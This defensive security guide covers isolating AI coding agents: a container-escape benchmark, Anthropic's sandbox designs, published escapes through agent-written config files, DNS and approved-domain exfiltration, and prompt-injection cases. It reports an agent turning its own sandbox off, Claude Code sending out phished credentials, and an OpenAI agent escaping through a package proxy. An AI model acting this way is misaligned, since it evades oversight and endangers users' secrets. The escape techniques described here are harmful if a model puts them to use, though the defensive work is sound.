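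The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine so that a successful escape would do no harm. They placed a text file in the virtual machine, outside the container, and counted an attempt as successful only if the model submitted the file's contents. The model had a command line inside the container and, in most tasks, administrator rights. The researchers told the model to escape but not which weakness was present. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a professional, and tasks at the two easiest levels should take under half an hour.

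Each model made five attempts at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well at levels 1 and 2, succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and failed every attempt at levels 4 and 5. Because there were so few attempts, the 95% range for the level 3 success rate is wide, from 26% to 56%. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

Smaller models escaped less often. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B escaped in 16% of all attempts, against about half for the two most successful models. This is little reassurance for the payments firm about its own open-weight model. In a second experiment, Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks roughly doubled when the researchers told it which weakness was present, and an attacker could include this information in instructions hidden in a document.

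Some scores also reflect a model's tendency to refuse or quit early more than its skill. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, against 50% for the older GPT-5, but it stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures and refused four tasks at the start. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training is the cause but can't confirm it.

The results were out of date within months. The researchers tested newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once on every task, including those at levels 4 and 5. The larger budget helped but doesn't fully explain this, because Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the same budget and each failed 30 or more attempts. Mythos Preview failed 14, and the sandbox had crashed in all of them.

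Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. A crash would still be a serious incident at the payments firm, since a kernel crash stops every container that shares the kernel, including any that process payments.

The benchmark measures what happens when a weakness exists and a model tries to use it. The researchers deliberately planted known weaknesses and instructed the models to escape, and nobody monitored the containers. The figures therefore don't estimate the chance that an ordinary coding agent will break out of a patched, carefully configured container. The benchmark didn't test hypervisors, so it doesn't measure how well Firecracker or Kata would contain a model. However, models found four ways out that the designers hadn't planned. Two of these used default login details for the surrounding virtual machine,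 so a carelessly configured virtual machine can evidently fail too.

Careful configuration removes the easy escapes, and installing updates promptly removes the known flaws in the kernel and container software, but neither protects against a kernel flaw that nobody has reported yet. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its guidance, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that containers alone are generally not a strong security boundary. It recommends hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unneeded network access and privileges. NVIDIA also recommends a separate kernel for coding agents and ranks gVisor between shared-kernel methods and full virtualisation.

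### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic's own products show when a company might choose something other than the strongest method. Its engineers compare three of them.

| Product | Where generated code runs | Main cost | What the user must understand | What a compromised agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, deleted after the session | Starting a container | Nothing | The container |
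| Claude Code, a coding agent | Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the developer's computer | Very little delay | Shell commands | The local workspace |
| Claude Cowork, an agent for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Booting the machine | Nothing | The folders the user has shared with it |

Claude Code and Cowork isolate code differently largely because their users differ. Developers can usually judge a shell command, so Anthropic lets them approve exceptions in Claude Code. By default, its sandbox lets the agent read files and write in the workspace but blocks network access, which cut permission requests by 84%. Office workers can't be expected to judge such commands, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with a fixed boundary. The machine can access only the chosen workspace and a settings folder, and the user's passwords stay outside it.

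The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the user had no working agent, even to explain the error. Anthropic then moved the agent program out but kept running generated code inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the generated code can reach. The argument is convincing as long as the agent program outside takes no other risky actions on the code's behalf. Local tools that users connect to Cowork also run outside, and Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

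Virtual machines also limit security monitoring, which matters to a payments firm. Companies often install software on every laptop to detect attacks, but it registers a virtual machine as a single process and can't show what the programs inside are doing. Anthropic lets administrators fetch event logs from Cowork afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic says that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network filter its own engineers wrote. Although this is a vendor's account of its own products, it supports a cautious rule that the payments firm, which has far fewer security engineers, should configure widely used isolation software and not write its own.

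### The agent sandbox taxonomy

Product descriptions seldom make clear which of these methods a vendor uses. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (Fahmy) scores seven layers of protection: separation from the host, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, control over individual actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength and a score from 0 to 3 for how finely the operator can adjust the control.

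The next table explains the strength scale. Its examples for separation from the host come from *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a longer set of scoring instructions.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces a limit | An ordinary process |
| 1 | The code can ignore or get around the limit | Any sandbox that allows exceptions |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, and the operator can change it | A basic container |
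| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can relax it while the code runs | Landlock, seccomp, Seatbelt, gVisor |
| 4 | The thing an attacker would need doesn't exist inside the sandbox | Firecracker, Kata |

Language-level interpreters can score anything from 0 to 4. A strong interpreter gives the code no path to the host, but a single memory bug in the interpreter still exposes the host process. According to the instructions, a score of 4 therefore carries a different risk for an interpreter than for a virtual machine.

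The scale measures the type of barrier, so some scores are hard to compare. Seatbelt and gVisor both get 3, although NVIDIA prefers gVisor to sandboxes that leave the whole kernel exposed. Docker applies a seccomp filter by default, so it could arguably get either 2 or 3. Claude Code gets 3 for separation from the host, although under the scoring instructions a sandbox with an exception mechanism can get at most 1. The 3 may be due to another instruction, which is to score each product in its strongest configuration, but a firm that leaves the exceptions on gets less protection than the score suggests.

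The taxonomy is most useful for finding gaps in other layers. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents' code in Firecracker, gets 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because the code can read any secret that a customer puts in its environment. Fahmy says the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials, which he says gives a false sense of security. He recommends combining products and taking the higher score in each layer. That is optimistic, because the scores combine only if both products cover the same processes, and a control that runs inside the sandbox fails if the sandbox is compromised.

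Fahmy marks the taxonomy as version 1.0, awaiting community review. His site lists an agent by the company Stakpak among his projects, and his example of combining products uses Stakpak's tool Warden. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece, the chief executive of the software company Coder praises the strength scale, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and says that nearly all the taxonomy's scores come from reading documentation. He also notes that it has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails, and that its logging score does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. The project supplies a test program that checks a sandbox from the inside, which the payments firm should run on its own configuration before relying on a published score.

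### Disposable and long-lived sandboxes

Even the most secure sandbox becomes riskier the longer it exists. NVIDIA notes that downloaded libraries, generated scripts, stored credentials and source code from earlier projects build up inside it. An attacker who takes over the agent then finds material that the current task never needed. Podala Narasimha adds that a sandbox that several users share in turn can carry harmful content from one session into the next.

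The minimum rule leads to the same conclusion, because a file left by a level 2 session could influence a later one at level 3, just as saved notes could. Deleting the sandbox removes that route without anyone having to inspect the files. Files the agent has written to a folder shared with the host remain, so the firm still has to check those.

Fahmy complains that deleting everything makes the agent repeatedly lose its installed libraries, saved build results and tool settings, although version control preserves the code. Snapshots can restore the libraries quickly, provided the firm builds the snapshots from its vetted packages and never saves one from a session that has read untrusted content. The firm can also start a pool of sandboxes in advance and give each task an unused one. Where the set-up is too slow for either method, NVIDIA suggests destroying and rebuilding the sandbox on a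 schedule, for example weekly.

### Choosing by trust level

| Trust level | Minimum isolation | How long the sandbox lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Display only | None, because nothing runs | Does not apply |
| 2. Closed sandbox | A microVM or full virtual machine without a network; gVisor where the hardware doesn't allow this | One run or one task |
| 3. Scoped access | An operating-system sandbox around everything the agent starts, or a virtual machine if the session may read untrusted content later | One task |
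| 4. Merged | The container in which the firm runs its other software, updated and without privileged mode | Until the next release |

The taxonomy's scoring instructions are stricter at level 3, because they call for strength 4 whenever a model has generated the code. This is safer but seems excessive for a developer watching an agent work on the firm's own files, with no text from strangers in the session. At level 2 there is no good reason to use weaker isolation, since the firm has already assumed that the code may be hostile.

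The analysts' tool runs on the firm's servers, where Kata fits best because the firm already manages its software as containers. Each question gets a new microVM with no network access and the analysts' usual packages already loaded in memory, and the host deletes it after reading the result table. The host sets the limits on each microVM's memory, processor time and running time, because code that took control of the microVM could remove limits set inside it. If the servers are rented machines that can't run virtual machines of their own, gVisor is an acceptable substitute, and Anthropic uses it for much the same job.

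An operating-system sandbox would be enough for most of the coding agent's sessions. But a session can fall from level 3 to level 2 when the developer asks about a public issue, and a running program can't move from a Seatbelt sandbox into a virtual machine. The firm should choose the isolation for the lowest level a session might reach, so the agent's commands run in a virtual machine from the start. The agent program stays on the laptop and keeps the connection to its provider. File edits and tool scripts also have to go through the virtual machine, or they become the kind of unsandboxed path NVIDIA warns about.

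Developers will accept this only if they can still do their ordinary work. *SideKernel* (2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs and tests five such products on 23 everyday capabilities. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers designed the test, and they caution that the result covers only the obstacles they tested. The firm should try a product on its own projects for a few weeks before requiring it. Its security staff also need logs from inside the virtual machine, because their laptop monitoring will no longer capture the agent's commands. Developers whose projects don't work in a virtual machine can keep the operating-system sandbox for the firm's own code. They can send any task that involves outside content to a virtual machine on a server.

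The fraud classifier most needs strong isolation while the firm converts its pickle file, so the closed sandbox for that step should be a virtual machine. The safetensors version is safer, but a flaw in the loading software could still let an attacker in, so the firm runs the classifier in its own microVM. The host passes transactions in and takes scores out through a local channel. Starting a new microVM for every transaction would be wasteful, since the classifier doesn't need to keep anything between transactions. Rebuilding the microVM weekly from the internal model registry is enough, as long as the firm also rebuilds it immediately after updating the loading libraries or the microVM's kernel.

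## Limiting the files that generated code can read and write

A virtual machine with its own kernel protects the laptop's operating system from generated code, but the payments firm's coding agent still has to change files that the developer uses. Products usually share the project folder with the sandbox, so whatever the agent writes there also appears on the laptop. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that Claude Cowork attached a Mac's whole disk to its virtual machine, so a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel could expose all the user's files. Anthropic closed the vulnerability report without a fix, though newer versions run in the cloud by default. The firm should check which folders a virtual machine attaches before relying on it.

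### Four rules in order of precedence

NVIDIA's testers arrange file access into four rules. A request goes down the list until one of them covers it.

1. The company denies access to certain sensitive files. Neither a developer's own settings nor a click on "approve" can lift the denial.
2. Inside the workspace, the agent reads and writes freely, except that it may not change configuration files.
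3. Outside the workspace, the agent may do a few named things that a task needs, such as reading one particular key.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else, unless the developer approves the individual request.

The order of the rules causes a problem for NVIDIA's own example of a named exception, a single key in the folder where developers keep their keys for logging in to other machines. If the company denies the whole folder under the first rule, the exception never takes effect. The company then has to deny the other keys one by one, or keep the needed key out of the sandbox and let a credential broker use it.

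NVIDIA also says the agent program must not remember approvals. A developer might have a good reason to let the agent edit her shell's start-up file once. If the program stores that approval, an injected instruction can make the agent change the same file a week later without anyone being asked. Asking every time is bearable only if the second and third rules cover nearly all ordinary work.

NVIDIA treats limits on writing as mandatory and limits on reading as recommended. Claude Code's default sandbox also restricts writing more than reading. A payments firm should restrict both, because if generated code can read the whole home folder, only the network block stops it from sending out the developer's keys. Some sandboxes need to read files from outside, for example to copy the developer's usual settings. NVIDIA suggests allowing those reads while the sandbox starts and blocking them afterwards.

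The operating system has to enforce the rules, since the agent program can't control the subprocesses it starts. Checks on file locations can fail if the workspace contains a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, because that location may be outside the workspace. Anthropic warns that the software must follow the link before checking the location. Cowork lets the user attach a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode is useful for work that version control doesn't cover, although the agent can still overwrite a file's contents.

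### Files that act as code

Many configuration files name a command that some program will run, or change what a program does the next time it starts, so they can be harmful even though they mostly contain settings. The table lists the kinds that NVIDIA singles out.

| Kind of file | What a malicious change can do | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shell start-up file | Run commands with the user's rights | When the user opens a terminal |
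| Program in the user's own program folder | Replace a common tool such as Python with a tampered copy | When anyone next uses the tool |
| Settings for Git (the usual version-control program) or a download tool | Redirect data to an attacker's address | At the next transfer |
| Hook, a command tied to an event | Run the attacker's command | When the event happens, for example when the user sends a prompt |
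| Tool settings, which say how to start a tool for the agent | Start a different program | When the agent loads its tools |
| Rules file, with standing instructions for the agent | Add an attacker's instructions | In every later session |
| The agent's permission settings | Let the agent run commands that it had to ask about | As soon as the agent program reads the settings |

A rules file contains only text, but it has the same effect as the saved notes that the minimum rule keeps at level 2. The agent reads it at the start of each session and treats it as the developer's own instructions. If somebody commits a poisoned hook or rules file to the shared repository, every colleague who copies the project gets it.

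NVIDIA therefore wants agents blocked from changing agent configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace, even with the user's approval. People must edit these files by hand. This strict rule will inconvenience developers, who like to give agents dull work such as setting up a project. But allowing approvals would mean asking a tired person to judge a line of settings whose effect may appear days later in another program.

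The firm still has to decide which files to protect. A practical rule is to stop the agent from writing files that a program outside the sandbox will act on automatically. Protecting every file that can lead to execution would be less practical, because the agent couldn't even write tests. Under the narrower rule, the agent can write ordinary test files, which it runs inside its sandbox, but not an editor task that starts when the developer opens the project. Files that only the build server acts on can be an exception, since they can be reviewed before merging.

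### How a permitted file gets out

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven ways around the sandboxes of four products: the code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises the series. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that the sandbox's rules allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it.

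| Product | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook settings in the workspace ran commands outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor's Python helper ran an interpreter that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Cursor | Rules based on folder names missed a Git folder with another name, and the editor's Git helper ran a command from it | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
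| Antigravity | The host later ran an editor task that the agent had written | Google downgraded the report |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox profile allowed whatever it didn't forbid | Google downgraded the report |
| Codex | A list of safe commands approved a Git command by its name and ignored its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Fixed |

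Four of the seven are what Cohen and colleagues call workspace configuration that is really code. An editor has many helpers that read project files automatically, for example to find the right version of Python, check which files have changed, or load the project's tasks. Their designers assumed that a person had written or at least reviewed those files, which was usually true until agents started writing them.

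Antigravity's sandbox profile shows why a list of denials isn't enough. It allows everything it doesn't explicitly deny, so it works only if its designers have thought of every dangerous feature in macOS, and they missed some. NVIDIA's first rule is also a list of denials, but its fourth rule blocks whatever the other rules don't mention, so a gap in the list leads to a prompt instead of an escape.

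The Codex flaw came from judging a command by its name. Git commands that normally only display information can also write files or start other programs, depending on their arguments and the project's settings. Cohen and colleagues recommend judging the exact command and its possible side effects, but that is difficult for a tool with as many options as Git. The firm does better to rely on operating system limits, which NVIDIA says should make lists of commands redundant.

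Docker is a background service with wide rights over the machine, so an agent that can send it requests can use it to do things the agent's sandbox forbids. Laptops often run similar services, such as package managers and local databases. Pillar lists one security advisory for a problem that affected three products, so a firm should ask its product's vendor which version contains the fix.

Google classed both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because an attack needs social engineering, or a user who trusts a repository containing a prompt injection. Google patched neither, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which credits the news site Neowin. Needing the user's help does make an attack less likely, but developers routinely copy and open strangers' projects, and protecting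 them when they do is a large part of the purpose of an agent's sandbox.

Pillar sells software that records which files an agent wrote and which programs later ran them, and its summary of the series also describes that product. However, the vendors fixed five of the findings and Google accepted the other two as valid, so the evidence doesn't come only from Pillar. The findings show that the route exists in widely used products, but not how often anyone has used it against a company.

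Editor extensions had weaknesses of this sort before agents did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* describes four flaws in extensions for Microsoft's editor VS Code, with more than 128 million downloads in total. One flaw let an attacker run code by persuading the user to change a settings file, and the other three were in preview tools. In February 2026 the researchers who found the flaws said that three were still unpatched. An agent in the workspace can change the settings file itself, so an attacker may not need to persuade the user.

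### Settings read before the developer agrees

Many editors and agents ask users whether they trust a folder when they open a new project. This protects users only if the program doesn't act on anything in the folder before they answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted too early. In the simplest case, it read the project's settings during start-up, before asking the question. A hook in those settings would run as soon as a developer opened a stranger's project, even if she only meant to look at a proposed change. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by reading and running project settings only after the user has accepted the folder. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request arriving from the internet.

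OpenAI's Codex had a similar flaw. It started tools named in a project's settings without asking the developer, according to Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap*. The security company Check Point reported this on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI released a fix thirteen days later. Check Point also found that Codex checked only whether a tool's entry existed, not what it contained, so an attacker could get a harmless entry accepted and replace it afterwards. Consent should therefore apply to the contents of the settings. The program can store a hash of what the developer accepted and ask again when the hash changes.

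### Preview panes and built-in browsers

Coding agents increasingly include a panel that displays web pages, so developers can see the site they are building or a report the agent has produced. These pages can contain JavaScript programs. An ordinary browser assumes that any page may be hostile, so its rules prevent pages from running commands on the computer, prevent local files from reading other local files, and let only the browser itself fill in the address bar. On 29 October 2026 the security firm Forever Security reported that the built-in browsers of five products each broke one of these rules. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes the effects and the vendors' replies.

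| Product | Effect | Vendor's reply | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | A web file in the project could read the rest of the disk | OpenAI had not answered a report of 27 July | Open |
| VS Code | The same | Microsoft declined the report | Open |
| Claude Desktop | The same | Anthropic declined Forever's report and accepted another firm's, filed a day later | Closed |
| Cursor | A page could run a program with the developer's rights after one key press | No reply to the researchers | Fixed on 1 October |
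| GitHub Copilot | A page could show a false address over a fake sign-in form | GitHub fixed it before Forever had reported it | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |

*Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) also lists Codex and VS Code as open a day later. Cornelißen notes that Forever sells monitoring for agents, so its report is partly advertising, but considers the technical details well documented.

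Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever's reports because the user had already accepted the project folder. This makes some sense, since a developer who trusts a project will probably run its tests, and a hostile test can read her files as easily as a hostile web page can. But the argument fails when the agent runs those tests in a sandbox, because she has then agreed to let the project's code run with restricted access, while the preview gives it access to her whole disk. Forever's researcher Gal Weizman adds that an agent is unusable in a folder the user hasn't trusted, so everyone accepts the prompt.

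The accepted report on Claude came from the security firm Noma Labs, which called its finding SneakPeek. Anthropic rated it 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* explains that the preview displayed some files by a second route that its protections didn't fully cover. A script in a report file could then read keys from the disk and send them away without a new permission prompt. Anthropic blocked the file access, the researchers found a way around the block, and Anthropic released a lasting fix in version 1.30096.1. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* dates the fix to August.

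ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who handle very sensitive data, had a comparable problem. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that pop-up windows from a previewed page could escape the preview's restrictions, and that OpenAI has fixed this on its servers.

The SneakPeek repair needed two attempts because the first closed only one of the preview's routes to the files. A preview that runs inside the agent's virtual machine can be just as faulty, but it can expose only the project's own files. Until Codex and VS Code have fixes, the payments firm should open HTML files in the virtual machine or in a standalone browser, never in the built-in browser. Weizman also advises teams to review the projects they have already marked as trusted and check the HTML files in them.

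In Forever's test of Cursor, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again when the sandbox blocked a command, although nothing on the page had told it to. File rules can hardly constrain an agent that can turn them off, so only a person should be able to switch the sandbox off.

### Remedies and their limits

The most effective remedy is to run the editor's helpers under the same restrictions as the agent. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor and everything it starts in the sandbox, under a separate user account where possible. If the Python helper runs an altered interpreter there, the attacker gains nothing that the agent didn't already have. Several editors can show their window on the laptop while their helpers run on another machine, such as the virtual machine on the same laptop. Some add-ons don't work this way, and developers tend to install new ones without thinking about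 where they run.

Protected paths are the second line of defence, for programs that have to stay outside the virtual machine. They are easy to enforce, because the host can attach the files as read-only and the virtual machine can't change that. But files not on the list are left unprotected, as the flaw with Cursor's Git folders showed, so the firm needs to review the list whenever it approves a new editor or add-on.

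Access to privileged local services should be off unless a task requires it. Many projects need Docker to run their tests, and for those the firm can install a separate copy inside the virtual machine. A container the agent starts there can reach only what the virtual machine can reach.

Cohen and colleagues also want products to record whether a file came from the user, the repository or the agent. The record can't prevent an escape, but it lets the firm apply the minimum rule to files on disk. The agent program tracks only the files it edits directly, but the firm can find the files its commands write by comparing the workspace before and after each command. Version control is not enough for this, because projects usually exclude certain folders from it, and the Python interpreter that Pillar's researchers used would typically be in one of them.

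When the firm buys a coding agent, it can ask the vendor some of Pillar's questions, since knowing that the product has a sandbox does not answer them. The questions are which programs on the host act on files the agent has written, which local services the agent can reach, which commands skip approval, and whether the product can distinguish the agent's files from the user's.

### A file policy for the payments firm's laptops

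The firm's security staff write the policy once and distribute it through the software that manages the laptops. The host enforces it on the virtual machine that runs the agent, its commands and the editor's helpers.

| Rule | Files | What code in the virtual machine may do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company denial | Keys, saved passwords, browser data, customer records | Nothing | None |
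| 1. Company denial | The laptop's start-up files and program folders; its Docker service | Nothing | None |
| 1. Company denial | Hooks, editor tasks, tool settings, rules files, Git's settings and the agent's permissions, in any folder | Read | The developer edits them by hand, outside the agent |
| 2. Workspace | All other project files | Read and write | None needed |
| 3. Named exceptions | The store of vetted packages; the firm's coding guidelines | Read | Security staff add a path, with an end date |
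| 3. Named exceptions | A temporary folder and the Python environment, which exist only inside the virtual machine | Read and write | None needed |
| 4. Refusal by default | Everything else | Nothing | The developer approves one request at a time |

Suppose the agent is working on the public bug report about the firm's open-source library. The report contains a hidden instruction for coding agents to add an editor task that would run a script from the internet whenever somebody opens the project. The model follows the instruction.

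1. The agent tries to write the editor's task file. The file is inside the workspace, but the first rule comes before the second, so the write fails. No approval prompt appears.
2. The agent program returns a short explanation and suggests saving the proposal as plain text in a folder called `proposals`. In the *APPA* tests, agents finished far more work when a refusal came with a suggestion of this kind.
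3. The agent saves the text there. The second rule allows it, and no helper acts on that folder. The record stores the file's hash, the session and its trust level, which is 2.
4. The developer reads the proposal, doesn't recognise the address of the script, and deletes the file. Had it been a sensible task, she would have typed it into the settings herself and sent it to a colleague for review with the rest of the patch.

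If the firm had forgotten to put task files on its list, the agent would have written the file directly. The editor's task helper would then have tried to run the script inside the virtual machine, where the session has no network connection and no passwords. The record would show a new task file from a level 2 session. A check on the developer's commits can use that entry to stop the file from reaching colleagues, whose editors may not run in a virtual machine.

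The analysts' tool needs a much shorter policy, which lets the generated Python read one extract of the transaction records and write to one output folder. The same kind of escape is still possible because the application outside the sandbox reads the result. If the application loaded a table saved as a pickle file, the file could run an attacker's code with the application's rights. The application should accept only plain text with columns, check its size, and refuse anything else in the folder. The fraud classifier writes no files, so its microVM gets read-only access to the model folder. A hostile transaction that exploited the loading software still couldn't replace the weights.

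## Limiting network access and credentials

The payments firm's file policy prevents the coding agent from accessing saved passwords and customer records. But the agent has to read the firm's source code to do its job, and with unrestricted network access it could send that code anywhere.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced Claude Code's sandbox, calls for limits on both network and file access. Without network limits, a hijacked agent can send out any file it can read, including the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. If its file access is not limited, the agent can escape its sandbox and use the host's connection, for example by changing one of the start-up files that the firm's policy protects.

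In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. This required both network access and access to the credentials, so limiting either would have stopped it. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would also have sent them.

All 25 runs used one prompt, so the figure doesn't estimate how often phishing works on agents in general. A provider could also train a model to refuse any request to send a credentials file to an unknown address. That would help, but developers sometimes move credentials for good reasons, and an attacker can reword a request until the model accepts it, while rewording doesn't get past a network block.

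Claude Code's default sandbox relies mostly on its network limits to protect credentials, because commands inside it can still read the files where cloud and login keys are usually stored. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, these commands also inherit environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to the programs it starts and which often contain passwords. Once a developer approves a new domain, a command could send any of these secrets there. Administrators can block access to the key folders and remove cloud credentials from the variables that commands inherit. They should also change the default behaviour when the sandbox can't start, which is to show a warning and run the commands without it.

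### A network that starts closed

The most reliable way to deny network access by default is to give the sandbox no route to the outside. Its only connection is to a proxy, a program on the host that contacts other machines on its behalf. Suppose the coding agent runs a command that downloads a library:

1. The command can't open a connection itself, so it gives the proxy the name of the server it wants.
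2. The proxy looks for the name on the egress allowlist, the list of outside addresses that code in the sandbox may contact. If the name isn't there, the proxy refuses and logs the attempt.
3. The proxy looks up the server's numeric address and checks that too, since an approved name could otherwise lead to one of the firm's internal systems.
4. The proxy opens the connection and passes the data through.

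The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, where hostile code can't switch it off. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how the cloud company Vercel does this for Vercel Sandbox. A firewall on the host intercepts every connection from the microVM, so a program can't avoid the firewall by ignoring its proxy settings.

By default, Vercel gives a new sandbox access to the whole public internet unless the customer chooses a stricter mode. Claude Code's default is to ask the developer about each new domain, which is safer but depends on her judgement at a busy moment. Administrators can make it automatically block every domain that isn't on the company's approved list, and a payments firm should do so.

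Name lookups are an easily forgotten way for code to send out data. Before a program contacts example.com, it asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the site's numeric address, and the request usually reaches a server that the name's owner controls. Code that can only make these requests can still send out data by putting it in the name. A name can have up to 253 characters, enough for a short customer record, and the reply can carry instructions back.

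*AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found this gap in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs agents' code in isolation. Its sandbox mode was advertised as having no network access but allowed name lookups. Amazon called this intended behaviour and advised customers who need complete isolation to filter lookups and use another mode, in which they control the network themselves.

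Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, had a similar problem. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Docker applied its allowlist to web traffic but forwarded every name lookup. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the official record, lists versions from 0.13.0 up to 0.33.0 as affected. Docker also blocked ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, when creating a sandbox's network but, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), didn't restore the block when it rebuilt the network after a restart. A firm that tests its sandbox only at installation would miss a fault like this.

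The simplest remedy for lookups is to give the sandbox no lookup service and have the proxy do them, as in the third step above.

Code can also deceive a proxy that checks only the requested name. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's proxy accepts the name the code supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. The code might name an approved site but reach a different one on the same shared servers, which is called domain fronting. A company can supply its own proxy that decrypts the traffic and checks the real request. But that proxy then handles everything the agent sends in readable form, and some tools reject its certificate. As a compromise, Vercel decrypts only connections to domains where the customer has set rules about the request itself.

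### The package mirror

The coding agent needs software packages, but a public registry is a poor choice for an allowlist. Anyone can publish there, and if the registry accepts uploads at the same address it uses for downloads, code in the sandbox could publish the firm's files as a package. The firm's internal mirror of vetted packages therefore allows only downloads. The mirror also stops the agent from installing packages that the model invented, since they aren't on it.

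An attacker may break into the mirror itself. GitLab (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped to the internet through two previously unknown flaws in a package proxy on its allowlist. The firm's mirror should therefore have no route to the internet. A separate job, which no sandbox can contact, fetches new packages, checks them and copies them to the mirror.

Tuttle suggests limiting when a sandbox can connect to the network, as well as where it can connect. A sandbox can install its packages during a trusted set-up phase and lose access to the registry before any generated code runs. This suits the analysts' tool, whose packages the firm already loads from a snapshot. It is less suitable for the coding agent, which often needs new packages partway through a session, so that agent keeps its connection to the mirror until its session reads untrusted content.

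### What an approved address lets code do

Claude Cowork's allowlist has to include the address of Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without its model. An outside party showed Anthropic that an attacker could use this address to steal files. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a secret string that identifies an account to a service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved, so the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

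The proxy worked as designed, but it checked only where the data was going, not whose account would receive it. Approving the address so the agent could reach its model had therefore also approved uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function the address offers.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that reads every request to Anthropic's service. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its own servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

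That explains why the check isn't on Anthropic's servers, but hostile code could alter a proxy inside the virtual machine if it gained administrator rights there. A proxy on the laptop, outside the virtual machine, could also identify which machine had sent a request, and the code couldn't alter that proxy. Where possible, the payments firm should put its own checks there.

For each address on its allowlist, the firm should ask whether code can upload data there, into whose account, and whether the service will contact other addresses on request. The website that hosts the firm's code repositories is a risk because anyone can open an account there and receive uploaded files. Anthropic gives the same warning about github.com. The firm can leave the site off the allowlist and route Git traffic through a credential broker that accepts only requests for the firm's own repository.

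An approved server can forward data out of a sandbox even if nobody has broken into the server. On 12 October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how AIR's researchers sent a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. When the server processed the certificate, it sent a request containing the data to a server the attacker controlled. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so its firewall had no connection to that server to block. Vercel's firewall normally reads only the unencrypted opening of a connection, which probably explains why it missed the certificate.

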